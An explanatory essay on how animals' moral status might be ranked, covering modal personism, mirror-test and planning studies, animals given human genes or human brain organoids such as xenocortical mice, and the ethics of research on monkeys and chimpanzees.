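In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) suggests a new answer, that Fred matters more than an animal with a similar mind because he *could have been* a person. If an accident in infancy damaged Fred's brain, his life could have gone differently, whereas an ordinary macaque could never have been a person. Kagan calls this view modal personism, since philosophers use "modal" to describe claims about what is possible or necessary, but he is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

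The view captures part of how we feel about brain injuries, since we regret what the person has lost. But DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, doubts that regret has much to do with status. Supporters of an American football team may regret a narrowly missed field goal more than a wild miss, but the team gets no points for either.

DeGrazia also compares two infants born without the upper parts of their brains, who will never be conscious. In one, something went wrong during development in the womb. In the other, the cause was genetic, and we may suppose that this infant could not have existed with different genes. On Kagan's view, only the first infant has higher status, because only the first could have been a person. It is hard to see why doctors should owe more to that infant than to the other.

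Kagan's definition covers only beings that can no longer become persons, so it leaves out healthy newborns, who still can. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, argues that a future possibility should matter at least as much as a lost one, so the category should include potential persons too. But because a mature foetus is closer to becoming a person than a severely impaired adult is, the foetus might then matter more, a conclusion most people would reject.

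Both critics also imagine that scientists learn to alter a dog's brain so that it gradually becomes a person. Every ordinary dog might then count as a potential person, or at least as a being that could have been a person. The same would apply to macaques. Kagan could say that Fred's potential was internal while the dog's would come from outside, but McMahan thinks this difference is only one of degree.

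None of these answers protects every human while excluding every animal with a similar mind, and the Stanford entry concludes much the same about the theories it surveys. Liao's appeal to the genes for moral agency has problems of its own. We could lower Fred's protection, which almost nobody wants, or raise the macaque's. We could also say that being human is enough for strong protection whatever a person's abilities, but then cognitive complexity no longer explains why we may experiment on the macaque and not on Fred.

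### What animals do in front of mirrors

Ranking animals by cognition also requires evidence of what they can do. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the best-known test of self-awareness in 1970. According to Shmuely, Gallup's team gave four wild-born chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye above one eyebrow and behind one ear, where a chimpanzee can see it only in a mirror. When the chimpanzees recovered and saw their reflections, they paid attention to the marks. Monkeys did not, which Gallup called a "decisive difference".

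This ability does not follow kinship with humans. Orangutans pass the mirror test and most gorillas fail it, even though the orangutan line split from ours earlier. In a 1981 study, two gorillas at Houston Zoo looked at the mirror but showed no interest in their marks. A few gorillas have done better, including Koko, whom researchers had taught to sign. The biologist Daniel Povinelli suggested that gorillas had lost the ability during their evolution, and that Koko's unusual upbringing had brought it back.

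Rhesus macaques usually fail the mirror test too, but in 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained seven of them by shining an irritating laser spot on their faces while they sat at a mirror. After two to five weeks, the trained monkeys would touch a spot that did not irritate them or a patch of odourless dye. In their home cages, five of the seven used a mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see.

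The most surprising result is from the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. It passed a version of the mirror test that untrained macaques fail, though it is about as distantly related to us as a zebrafish is. In 2022, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported injecting a brown mark, which looks like a parasite, under the throat skin of 14 wrasse. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks had no such effect, and neither did seeing another fish with a brown mark.

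Researchers disagree about what these results show. Gallup maintained half a century later that only two kinds of great ape, chimpanzees and orangutans, clearly recognise themselves. Others, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, think self-awareness comes in degrees. A sceptic can say that the trained macaques merely learned to link a place in the mirror with a place on their faces. A wrasse might likewise match its reflection to its own body without any further idea of itself.

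Failures are just as hard to interpret. The test depends on sight, which puts animals that rely on smell at a disadvantage. An animal may also notice a mark and not care about it, as the wrasse perhaps did with the blue and green ones. Not all chimpanzees pass, and Gallup found that those reared in isolation showed no sign of recognising themselves. If the same is true of monkeys, a laboratory could rear a macaque alone and then use its failure as a reason to give it less protection.

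The mirror test also doesn't measure what matters in most of the moral theories. McMahan's discount for weak connections and DeGrazia and Millum's case for rights both depend on awareness of oneself over time, such as remembering last year or wanting something next year. Passing the test shows that an animal recognizes itself in the present, which is at best indirect evidence of awareness over time.

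### Planning in jays and learning in octopuses

Experiments on planning are more relevant. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues tested eight western scrub-jays, which belong to the crow family. The birds spent alternate mornings in two compartments and got breakfast in only one of them. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays nuts that they could store. The jays hid about three times as many in the compartment where they had gone hungry as in the other. They had not had a chance to learn what storing food there would achieve, so this is fairly good evidence that they were providing for the next morning, though it does not show that they imagined themselves waking up hungry.

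In 2010, Roland Anderson and colleagues reported introducing eight giant Pacific octopuses to two unfamiliar people, one who always fed them and one who always touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks, the octopuses were reacting differently to the two people. They could evidently tell individual humans apart and remember how each had treated them, but the study provides little evidence about whether an octopus thinks about its own future.

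Cognitive ability does not simply follow genetic closeness to humans. Mice and rats are much more closely related to us than jays or octopuses are, yet many rodents may plan less well than a scrub-jay. But no existing test places all these animals on a single scale, and an animal may be very good at one task and poor at another. For example, we can't judge how well a jay understands other minds from its memory for hidden food.

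### Which laboratory species gain and lose

Ranking animals by cognitive complexity instead of ancestry raises octopuses the most. By ancestry they rank level with fruit flies, while Kagan's tentative list places squid, their relatives, beside great apes. That is probably too generous, but an octopus could reasonably rank above a zebrafish and perhaps above a mouse. The rankings below are rough judgments, and the lifespans are typical for animals in good conditions.

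| Animal | Lifespan | Effect of ranking by cognition instead of ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Macaques | 25–30 years | Stay at or near the top |
| Marmosets | 10–15 years | Stay high, probably below macaques |
| Rats | 2–3 years | May move slightly ahead of mice |
| Mice | 2–3 years | May fall behind rats and perhaps octopuses |
| Zebrafish | 3–5 years | Fall behind octopuses |
| Octopuses | 1–2 years for common octopuses | Gain most |
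| Fruit flies | About 2 months | Stay at the bottom, now well below octopuses |

The octopus has a much weaker claim to greater protection if cognition matters only because it gives an animal more to lose. A common octopus may be cleverer than a mouse, but it has less life ahead of it. A painless death could therefore harm the octopus no more than the mouse, even if Kagan is right that the octopus has a higher moral status.

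## Animals given human genes or human brain tissue

Macaques, mice and octopuses differ in their genes, brains and lifespans, so comparing them rarely shows which difference matters morally. Some experiments make an animal more like humans without changing its species, such as those that have put human genes into monkeys or grown human brain tissue inside mice. The animal's mind may change greatly, slightly or not at all. If genetic likeness to humans matters in itself, the animal's moral status should rise even if its mind stays the same.

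### Monkeys with a human gene

People with certain mutations in a gene called *MCPH1* have very small brains, so geneticists suspected that the human version of the gene had helped the human brain to evolve. In 2019, Lei Shi, Bing Su and colleagues at the Kunming Institute of Zoology in China reported using a virus to put human copies of the gene into macaque embryos. They produced 11 monkeys that carried it, eight from the altered embryos and three in the next generation. Only five survived long enough for the brain scans and memory tests.

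The survivors' brains were no larger than usual, but their neurons and the insulation around their nerve fibres matured later, as they do in humans compared with other primates. In the memory test, a monkey saw a picture and had to pick it out again after a pause. The altered monkeys did better and responded faster than ordinary ones, although with so few animals the difference could be partly chance.

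The added copies of *MCPH1* made up less than a thousandth of one per cent of each monkey's genome, because the part of the gene that codes for a protein is about 2,500 letters long and no monkey carried more than nine copies. A macaque that matched humans at 93% of aligned letters would still match them at 93%. Overall genetic similarity therefore gives no reason to treat these monkeys differently from other macaques, even if their memories did improve.

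Su defended the work, saying that a few human genes could not turn a monkey into anything else. The geneticist James Sikela worried that the work would lead to more extreme alterations. Martin Styner, who helped to analyse the brain scans, said he had considered taking his name off the paper. Jacqueline Glover, a bioethicist, argued that making monkeys more human harms them because such an animal has nowhere to live a meaningful life. In 2010, Sikela, Glover and two colleagues had argued against putting genes of this kind into apes, which they thought were more likely than other species to be changed in humanlike ways and to suffer as a result.

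Glover's objection would be serious if an animal's needs changed but it was still kept in the same cage. Nothing reported about these macaques suggests that they needed to live differently from other macaques. The deaths of six of the 11 before they could be tested are a more certain harm.

In 2020, Michael Heide, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported a similar experiment on marmosets, using *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that arose in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage. They removed a few fetuses by caesarean section about 100 days into a pregnancy that usually lasts around 150. The fetuses' cortex was larger than normal and contained more neurons of certain types. Its surface, which is normally smooth in marmosets, had begun to fold.

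The researchers did not let any of these marmosets be born, so their memory was never tested. They thought it would be unethical to allow births before they knew what the gene did to a fetal brain. This avoided creating an animal whose needs nobody could predict, but the mothers still underwent surgery and the fetuses died.

Huttner's group later put the same gene into mice and raised them to adulthood. They had a larger cortex and more flexible memories than ordinary mice, and they seemed less anxious. If that is right, a human gene made these mice cleverer and perhaps slightly happier, so a more humanlike brain does not always mean more suffering.

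### How researchers made the xenocortical mice

Adding human brain tissue changes an animal far more than adding one gene. Researchers can grow human stem cells into small clumps of brain tissue called organoids, but an organoid in a dish has no blood supply and nothing to sense or control. Revah, Gore and colleagues put organoids into the brains of newborn rats (*Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, 2022). Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The researchers also trained rats to seek water when light switched on the human cells.

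Human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons, according to Sergiu Pașca, whose laboratory at Stanford University did the rat experiment. By the time transplanted human cells have grown a few millimetres, the animal's own cells have made most of the available connections. In September 2026, Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had removed this competition for connections. They aim to study brain disorders that arise before birth, according to Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026).

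The researchers first deleted a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cortex and the hippocampus. Cottier reports in *Human brain organoid transplants mesh with mouse brains, forming active neural circuits* that the resulting "apallial" mice had about half the normal brain volume. Pașca says the mice still moved around so well that nobody could tell by looking at them that anything was missing.

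Some of these mice, which were bred to lack most of their cortex, became "xenocortical" mice when they received four human brain organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, in the empty space soon after birth. Within three months, the human tissue made up more than 90% of their cortex by volume, according to Starr (2026), in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*. Blood vessels had grown into the tissue, and some of its nerve fibres reached as far as the spinal cord.

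The mouse kept its deeper brain structures and its cerebellum, which contains many neurons, as well as the other 10% or less of its cortex. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that about 14 million mouse neurons were removed and that the graft contained about 4 million human neurons. If an ordinary mouse has 50 to 70 million neurons, only about 7% to 10% of a xenocortical mouse's neurons are human, and it has some 10 million fewer neurons overall.

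The graft was also far from a working human cortex. After six months, it was about as mature as the cortex of a human fetus halfway through pregnancy, and it had not formed the usual layers. "They don't know where up and down really is," Pașca says of the transplanted cells. The grafts did contain cells resembling von Economo neurons, which researchers think are important for social behaviour in primates, elephants and dolphins. But having these cells does not show that an animal has the social abilities associated with them, and ordinary mice are social without them.

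### What the graft did to the mice

The researchers compared xenocortical mice with ordinary mice and with apallial mice that had received no graft.

| Behaviour | Apallial mice | Xenocortical mice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tasks | Worse than ordinary mice | Better than apallial mice |
| Interacting with other mice | Worse than ordinary mice | Better than apallial mice |
| Spontaneous behaviour | Different from ordinary mice | Between the other two groups |
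| Pulling away from heat or touch | Similar to ordinary mice | Similar to ordinary mice |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | More than xenocortical mice | Less than either other group |

Most of these results look like a partial repair, and Pașca thinks the human cells may be restoring some of what the mice had lost, though it is less clear how. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, says the study documents the graft's anatomical integration well, but not its functional integration. Mouse and human cells need connections to work together, but the presence of connections does not prove that they do. The graft might help in some other way, perhaps by releasing substances that keep nearby mouse cells healthy. A more direct test would be to switch off the human neurons for a few minutes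 and see whether the mouse's memory gets worse.

Xenocortical mice avoided the centre of the chamber more than either of the other groups, which does not fit the idea of a partial repair. If the graft had only restored lost functions, they should have fallen between the other two groups, as they did in their spontaneous behaviour. Researchers usually take avoiding the centre as a sign of anxiety. The xenocortical mice also stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice, another possible sign. Neither behaviour shows that they felt anxious, but both are reasons to check whether the graft made them worse off in some new way.

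The graft can also make a procedure more harmful. The xenocortical mice had trouble walking after the researchers deprived their brains of oxygen, while ordinary mice are resilient to low oxygen. This makes xenocortical mice useful for studying cerebral palsy, but it also means that regulators cannot judge a procedure's harm to them by its effect on ordinary mice.

### When familiar signs of distress may mislead

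All three groups pulled away from heat and touch in much the same way, even though the apallial mice lacked most of their cortex. These similar reactions offer little reassurance, because a test that gives the same result with and without a cortex is unlikely to detect how a new cortex affects the feeling of pain.

The neuroethicist Andrea Lavazza (2026) argues in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that in this case we should stop treating sentience as a fixed property of the species. It may change as the mouse develops without a cortex, after the transplant, and as the graft matures. The mouse might come to suffer more, suffer as before but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret.

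The second possibility is probably the easiest to imagine. Laboratory staff judge a mouse's pain partly from its face, posture and movements. Since the human neurons send fibres to the spinal cord, they might alter how the mouse moves without altering what it feels, so a mouse in pain could look calm to a technician.

Duke University law and philosophy professor Nita Farahany and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have similar concerns. Lavazza reports that they propose checking the animals at intervals set in advance and letting oversight committees change, pause or stop a study if the familiar signs become less reliable. Scheduled checks matter because staff who wait for something to look wrong could miss the cases that worry Farahany and Seth. Lavazza adds that the criteria for stopping should become more cautious as the graft matures.

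It is hard to tell when a sign of pain has become unreliable, because nobody can compare it directly with what the mouse feels. Committees could check whether several signs still agree. In an ordinary injured mouse, a painkiller should relax the face and restore normal activity, and the mouse should prefer the place where it received the drug. If a mouse with grafted human brain tissue sought out the drug but its face never changed, its face would no longer be a good guide to its pain. Failing to seek the drug would be weaker evidence that the mouse felt no pain, because a mouse with a damaged memory might not remember where it got relief.

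Kaganovsky and colleagues took substantial precautions. They gave the mice extra food, weaned them late, and used anaesthesia and pain relief. They consulted bioethicists beforehand and convened an outside committee that included a patient representative. Farahany served unpaid on an external board that advised on the work.

The researchers ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. According to NPR, the cells had not yet formed a connection that experts on human development consider a hallmark of consciousness. Farahany agrees with this limit but asks whether an animal that is becoming conscious might already have interests.

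The limit is a sensible precaution against creating something like a human fetus's consciousness. But it does little to protect the mouse, which may be conscious even without the graft. Lavazza points out that an animal that has lost much of its cortex may still feel pain, because deeper structures may contribute to it. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that some children born with almost no cortex seem to be conscious, since they smile, laugh and cry in response to what happens around them. Other researchers dispute this interpretation, but it is a good reason not to assume that an apallial mouse feels nothing.

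Making the mice also harmed animals that never received a graft. The breeding protocol involved killing most of the littermates that had an intact cortex so they would not compete with the apallial pups for resources. Lavazza thinks regulators should count these deaths, and the removal of the cortex, as part of the experiment's harm. He also notes that scientists often present organoids as a replacement for animals, but in this case they were a reason to breed a new kind of animal.

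### Four measures applied to one mouse

A xenocortical mouse has two genomes, so genetic similarity to humans is not a clear guide to its moral status. If only the cortex counts, the mouse is more than 90% human by volume and would seem to deserve more protection than a chimpanzee. If every neuron counts, it is at most 10% human, and if every cell in the body counts, it is almost entirely mouse. Anyone who bases moral status on genetic closeness has to choose between these figures, and nothing in the DNA is a reason to prefer one. Using ancestry instead does not resolve the problem, because the human cells have human ancestors while the mouse has the same ancestors as its siblings.

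If the xenocortical mouse is sentient, it has the same basic claim to moral consideration as any other sentient mouse. Its sentience is less certain, because the neocortex is one of the main reasons scientists are so confident that mammals are sentient. But that doubt hardly justifies operating on the mouse without an anaesthetic.

The xenocortical mouse may have a greater or lesser capacity to suffer than an ordinary mouse. It would rank lower by neuron count, but its behaviour in the dark chamber hints at more anxiety. Until researchers know more, if they judge moral status by the capacity to suffer, they must give it at least as much pain relief as an ordinary mouse and check repeatedly whether that is enough.

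Ranking animals by cognitive complexity would give the xenocortical mouse no more protection than an ordinary mouse, and possibly less. Its memory improved only compared with apallial mice, and nothing so far suggests it gained a human ability. By this measure, the intact littermates that the breeders killed had at least as strong a claim to protection as the mice they kept.

### Whether human tissue matters in itself

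Genetic similarity is the only one of the four measures that could rank the xenocortical mouse far above an ordinary mouse, and only if human tissue counts morally in its own right. Many people feel uneasy about human brain cells in a mouse, and they may suspect that the mouse's abilities are not what matters.

Human tissue outside the brain does not seem to raise an animal's moral status. Immunologists have long given mice human immune cells, and this is not generally thought to entitle the mice to better treatment. Likewise, patients with Parkinson's disease who received brain cells from pig fetuses in the 1990s clearly did not lose any moral status as a result.

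A defender can reply that the pig cells are too few to make a difference, and that the brain is special in a way the immune system is not. The second reply is plausible, but brains seem special because of what they do. Suppose scientists fill the empty space in one apallial mouse with human tissue and in another with rat tissue, and the two mice end up with exactly the same feelings, memories and abilities. It is hard to see why we would owe the first mouse anything we don't owe the second.

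Phillip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy offered a different defence in 2005, arguing that it is an affront to human dignity to put the physical basis of human abilities into a body where those abilities cannot develop properly. This may explain some of the unease. But the wrong they describe is done to humanity, or to the value of human abilities, and not to the mouse. It would be a reason not to create such a mouse, but it would not help decide how to treat one that already exists.

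Someone who donated skin cells for medical research may not want them to become part of a mouse's brain. This is a reason to ask for the donor's permission, but it does not raise the mouse's moral status.

The alternative view is that human tissue matters morally only if it changes what the animal can feel or do. This view fits Arnason's ranking of species by cognitive ability, in which a mouse given human cells should move up only if its abilities improve.

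The philosopher Julian Koplin warned in 2019 against asking whether such an animal has developed *uniquely human* abilities. Some abilities that only humans have, such as perhaps doing crosswords, are morally trivial, and some important ones, such as feeling pain, are not unique to us. Koplin also argues that an ability does not lose its importance when we discover that other animals share it. He is right. The xenocortical mice could be far worse off than other mice without having any human thoughts, so the finding that they are still mice in most respects is only partly reassuring.

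Human brain tissue can be indirect evidence of what an animal can think or feel. It is the only tissue known to support human thought, so finding four million human neurons in a mouse is a good reason to examine that mouse carefully. Indirect evidence normally matters less once there is direct evidence about the animal, but here it should count for more than usual because the graft may have made the direct evidence less reliable.

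### The status of cleverer animals

Some animals given human cells seem to have become cleverer. Loike's *When Does a Smart Mouse Become Human?* describes how Steve Goldman's laboratory at the University of Rochester transplanted human glial cells, which support neurons and affect how they communicate, into mice. These mice outperformed normal ones almost fourfold in various tests. This is a much clearer improvement than any reported in the xenocortical mice, though it does not mean Goldman's mice were four times as intelligent as normal ones.

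In an interview with Hamilton (2018), Farahany asked which rules should apply to an enhanced mouse. A scientist may kill an ordinary laboratory mouse at the end of an experiment, whereas research chimpanzees may be retired. The answer should depend on which abilities improved. On theories of graded status, a mouse that learns mazes faster might have slightly higher moral status than an ordinary mouse, but its status would still be far below a chimpanzee's. It also does not have much more to lose by dying, since it will not live longer than an ordinary mouse and may have no stronger sense of its future.

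The animal's suffering might be a greater concern. Among other improvements, Goldman's mice learned sooner to fear a sound that came before a shock. They would presumably start dreading the sound sooner, so the same series of shocks could be worse for them, even if each shock hurt no more.

Erler (2024) considers whether a transplant could ever give an animal full moral status. Some scientists and bioethicists call this worry premature, but he thinks they set the standard for full status too high. He argues that a monkey with a human graft could become a borderline person, as great apes are, well before it resembled a normal adult human.

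Human brain tissue grafted into a mouse is unlikely to develop very far, partly because mice die too soon. Human neurons develop at roughly their normal pace even inside a mouse, which lives for only two or three years, so the graft could never become more mature than a toddler's cortex. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, admires the new grafting technique but is wary of using it in larger animals that live longer. A human graft in a macaque would have decades to mature.

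## The conflict over using monkeys and apes because their brains resemble ours

Researchers who graft human tissue into a mouse are trying to make its brain more like ours. A macaque's brain is already far more like ours than a mouse's is. Many neuroscientists want to study macaques for that reason, and many other people want them to stop for much the same reason. The dilemma goes like this:

1. The more an animal's brain resembles ours, the more an experiment on it can teach us about the human brain.
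2. The more an animal's brain resembles ours, the more likely the animal is to suffer or think as we do.
3. The more likely an animal is to suffer or think as we do, the stronger the moral case against harming it in an experiment.
4. So the animals that could teach us most are the ones we have most reason to leave alone.

Two brains can be alike in their genes, in their circuits (sets of connected neurons that do a particular job, such as steering the eyes) or in the experiences they produce. "Resemblance" in the argument covers all three. If genetic similarity is only a proxy, similarity of experience is what matters morally, while a scientist may need only similar genes or circuits.

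In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve impulse travels, using a squid nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. Human nerve fibres work in much the same way, although the rest of a squid's nervous system is very different from ours. Geneticists can also put a mutation into a fly to learn what it does to a cell. So the first premise is false for many questions, but it is more plausible for those about large parts of the brain, such as how the frontal cortex guides a decision.

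The second premise has exceptions too. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made many of their discoveries about the visual cortex by recording from cats and monkeys under anaesthesia. The circuits that detect edges kept working while the animals, as far as anyone could tell, felt nothing. But nobody can study attention or decisions in an unconscious monkey, which is why much of today's research requires awake monkeys.

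### What monkeys offer neuroscientists

For *The neuroscience questions that need nonhuman primates* (2026), the neuroscience news site The Transmitter asked 17 neuroscientists what might remain unknown if support for primate research keeps falling. The European Animal Research Association (EARA), which defends animal research, summarises their answers in *Monkeys are essential in key areas of neuroscience*. The last column of this table addresses whether each similarity is also a reason to expect more suffering.

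| Area | Likeness to humans that researchers cite | Reason to expect more suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Forward-facing eyes and a fovea, the part of the retina that sees fine detail | No |
| Cognition | A large prefrontal cortex and complex reasoning | Possibly, if the monkey remembers and dreads procedures |
| Movement | Advanced motor control, and poor recovery after a stroke | Not in itself, although a disability may last longer |
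| Social behaviour and emotion | Long-term relationships, and states like depression and anxiety | Yes |
| Development and ageing | Stages of life like ours, in a shorter lifetime | No, but a study may take years |

The case for using monkeys and apes is strongest in vision research. Mice have no fovea, so scientists can't use them to study how it works. People do, and some volunteer for brain scans or let scientists record from electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. But a scan combines the activity of many thousands of neurons, and doctors choose where the electrodes go and usually remove them within weeks.

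Macaques are useful to vision scientists because, like humans, they have a fovea. Having a fovea doesn't make an animal suffer more, but macaques also resemble humans in ways that worry critics. They need companions and may dread the restraint chair.

The 17 neuroscientists had all worked with primates. They know better than almost anyone what they can't learn from mice, but their careers also depend on whether primate experiments are seen as necessary.

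### What monkeys contributed to deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is one of the treatments that defenders of monkey research cite most often. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain, and a device in the chest sends rapid electrical pulses through them. The pulses can greatly reduce tremor, stiffness and slowness. Well over 100,000 people have had the operation.

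The idea of using rapid pulses came from human patients. In 1987, Alim-Louis Benabid, a surgeon in Grenoble, was treating tremor by destroying a small part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. He used electrical pulses beforehand to check that he had found the right place, and noticed that fast pulses alone stopped the tremor. He began leaving electrodes in place instead of destroying tissue.

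Research on monkeys contributed much more to the choice of today's most common target, the subthalamic nucleus. In 1982, several young drug users in California suddenly became stiff and almost unable to move after injecting a synthetic opioid contaminated with the chemical MPTP. Researchers then gave MPTP to monkeys, which developed similar symptoms, although rats largely resist it. Mahlon DeLong and his colleagues found unusually high activity in the monkeys' subthalamic nucleus, and in 1990 they reported that destroying it relieved the symptoms. In 1993, a French group reported that fast electrical pulses there also helped parkinsonian monkeys, and Benabid's team began stimulating the same place in patients around the same time.

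The experiments on monkeys probably brought the treatment forward, though nobody can know by how many years, and made it safer to try. Surgeons had good reason to avoid the subthalamic nucleus, because damage there can make people fling their limbs about uncontrollably. Critics can fairly say that surgeons might still have found this target through cautious trials in patients, who could have agreed to the risk.

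The monkeys were useful because their brain circuits resemble ours. MPTP kills dopamine-producing cells within days, whereas Parkinson's disease kills them over many years, so the monkeys were a good guide to what goes wrong in the circuit once the cells are dead, but a much worse guide to keeping the cells alive. In 1996, researchers reported that GDNF, a protein that helps these cells survive, improved movement in monkeys given MPTP. Controlled trials in patients, published in 2003 and 2006, found no significant benefit, although the way doctors delivered the protein may have been part of the problem.

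DeLong could have made his discovery just as well with an animal that had the same faulty circuit but no feelings. But the macaques and other monkeys that scientists used could feel, and some monkeys given MPTP become too disabled to feed themselves.

### Models of depression and anxiety

In psychiatric research, the resemblance that makes an animal useful is much harder to separate from its suffering. A monkey that cannot move properly can be a good model of Parkinson's disease whether or not it is miserable. But misery is a large part of depression, so an animal model without it may lack the symptom patients most want treated.

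In 2019, a University of Cambridge group that includes the neuroscientist Angela Roberts reported an experiment of this kind on marmosets. The researchers overactivated area 25, a small part of the frontal cortex that is overactive in some people with depression. The marmosets became less excited when they expected a treat and less willing to work for one, but reacted normally while eating it. Ketamine, which relieves depression in some patients, reduced the effect on the marmosets' anticipation.

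A defender could say that the experiment reproduced a circuit and a change in behaviour, and that nobody needs to claim the marmosets felt low. This would make the experiment less worrying, but also weaker evidence that a drug relieves low mood in people. If the marmosets did feel low, the experiment is a better model of human low mood, and the objection to it is stronger.

Some psychiatric models can still be useful without being cruel. Researchers can study a symptom that matters to patients, such as losing interest in rewards, without reproducing the whole illness. They can also produce that symptom briefly in an animal that otherwise lives well, which is very different from rearing a monkey in isolation. *Understanding them to understand ourselves* describes studies of the monkey prefrontal cortex that are leading to possible new treatments for depression and anxiety.

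According to EARA's summary, monkeys can experience states that mirror human depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Researchers who give this as a reason to use monkeys can argue that the benefits outweigh the monkeys' suffering, but they can hardly doubt that the monkeys suffer.

This argument also applies to mice. If a mouse feels nothing like despair, a test in which an antidepressant keeps it swimming longer is poor evidence about despair in people.

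### Whether results in monkeys apply to people

Many critics dispute the first premise, saying that monkeys are a poor guide to humans. In the Center for Humane Economy's *A National Primate Testing Facility Makes a Moral U-Turn*, the campaigners Tamara Drake and Wayne Pacelle list differences in immune signalling, metabolism and gene regulation that can change how a drug works. They add that chronic stress alters many of the systems researchers want to study, and that more than 90% of drugs entering human trials never win approval.

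The 90% figure is weak evidence of how well monkeys predict human results, because it covers every kind of drug and companies test most of them on rodents as well. It also leaves out drugs that never reached human trials because they poisoned animals. A fairer test would compare how well monkeys, mice and human cells each predict the effects of one kind of drug in patients.

The stroke drug NXY-059 protected the brains of rats and reduced disability in marmosets, but in 2007 a trial with more than 3,000 patients found that it did not work. Stroke researchers had hoped that testing in a primate would prevent such failures.

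Some of the critics' other evidence is weak. In *OHSU enters talks that could convert primate research center into sanctuary*, Templeton (2026) reports that the pathologist Melissa Lee told a university board in Oregon that humans have 46 chromosomes and rhesus monkeys 42. But the number of chromosomes is a very poor measure of similarity between species. Reeves's muntjac, a small Chinese deer, has 46 like us, while chimpanzees have 48.

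Critics can consistently argue that monkeys are too unlike us to be useful and so like us that using them is wrong, because a monkey might break down a drug differently from a person and still feel fear in much the same way. Defenders can likewise say that a monkey's visual circuits are almost the same as ours while its inner life is poorer. Both sides need separate evidence for each kind of likeness, which an overall impression of how closely monkeys resemble us can't provide.

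Human organoids, one alternative to monkeys, are a perfect genetic match but have no senses or body. An organoid could replace a monkey in a study of how a virus enters neurons, but not in a study of how the brain decides where to look. Jay Rappaport, who directs a primate centre at Tulane University, says in EARA's summary that the new methods are "not quite ready to replace whole animals". The Dutch campaign group Proefdiervrij replies that monkeys were only ever the "least bad" models, and that human-centred models are now better. Both could be right about different experiments. If an organoid ever began to perceive, using it would raise the same dilemma as using a monkey.

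### The Weatherall report and its critics

In 2006, a British working group chaired by the physician David Weatherall published *The Use of Non-Human Primates in Research*. It found a strong scientific case for using monkeys in some experiments, provided that regulators judge each experiment separately and no other method will do. These conditions don't remove the dilemma, because the experiments that pass are mostly those in which the monkey's likeness to us matters most.

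The working group also defended the research on ethical grounds. One of its thought experiments was a hospital fire in which most of us would rescue people before animals. Arnason returned to the report in 2018 and argued that research on primates can be ethically justified. The philosopher Catia Faria replied in the same journal and called his case "flimsy" in her title. Arnason allows that animals may have a lower moral status than people, whereas Faria rejects speciesism.

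The fire example only weakly supports animal experiments, even if Arnason is right about moral status. A firefighter who carries out a patient and leaves a macaque behind has not used the macaque for anything. A closer comparison would be a fire in which the firefighter could save the patient only by injuring the macaque. Many people would still think she should. But she would be saving someone in front of her, while most brain experiments harm animals now for a benefit to patients that is uncertain and many years away.

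Defenders of the report can say that the fire example was meant to show only that humans matter more, and that regulators still have to weigh the harm. Even this conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a patient usually has more to lose by dying than a macaque does. A firefighter who gave equal interests equal weight would therefore normally save the patient too.

The bioethicist L. Syd M Johnson, the philosopher Andrew Fenton and the primatologist Mary Lee Jensvold propose a much stricter approach that would give primates the kind of protection that vulnerable human research subjects have. Young children are the obvious comparison, since they can't give informed consent either. US rules generally let researchers expose a child to more than slight risks only if the child might benefit directly. A parent must agree, and so must the child if old enough.

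Rules like these, if applied to monkeys, would allow many studies of behaviour and trials of treatments for monkeys that were already ill. They would rule out implanting electrodes in a healthy macaque to learn how vision works. Fenton had argued earlier that chimpanzees can refuse to take part in research even though they cannot consent to it. Researchers could apply this idea to monkeys by letting them walk away from a task, but this would be a poor test of willingness if the monkeys had to work to drink.

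The proposal is awkward for scientists who call monkeys good substitutes for human subjects, because they need to explain why monkeys should not get the same protection. They can answer that monkeys have brain circuits like ours but lack our moral status. But they would then have to say what gives a human infant a higher status than a monkey, which the argument from marginal cases makes difficult.

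### How American research on chimpanzees ended

Chimpanzees show most clearly what happens when officials take the dilemma seriously. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, published a review of chimpanzee research for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. Its committee said that biomedical experiments should meet three criteria:

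1. The knowledge must be necessary to advance the public's health.
2. No other method can provide it, and researchers could not ethically get it from human subjects.
3. The chimpanzees must live in physical and social surroundings suited to their species, or in their natural habitat.

The committee had different criteria for studies of behaviour, thought and comparative genetics. The studies had to offer insights that scientists could not get otherwise. The chimpanzees had to go along with the procedures willingly, and the researchers had to keep pain and distress to a minimum.

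The committee concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It made an exception for some antibody treatments already in development, and could not agree on whether scientists still needed chimpanzees to develop a hepatitis C vaccine.

The first two of these criteria are about scientific need, and they largely determined which experiments could continue. They aren't specific to chimpanzees, and many experiments on mice would fail them. The rules on housing and willingness are about the animals' minds. Genes are a reason for having special criteria at all, since the committee wrote that chimpanzees' genetic closeness to us, and the biology and behaviour that result from it, make them uniquely valuable and mean that using them requires greater justification.

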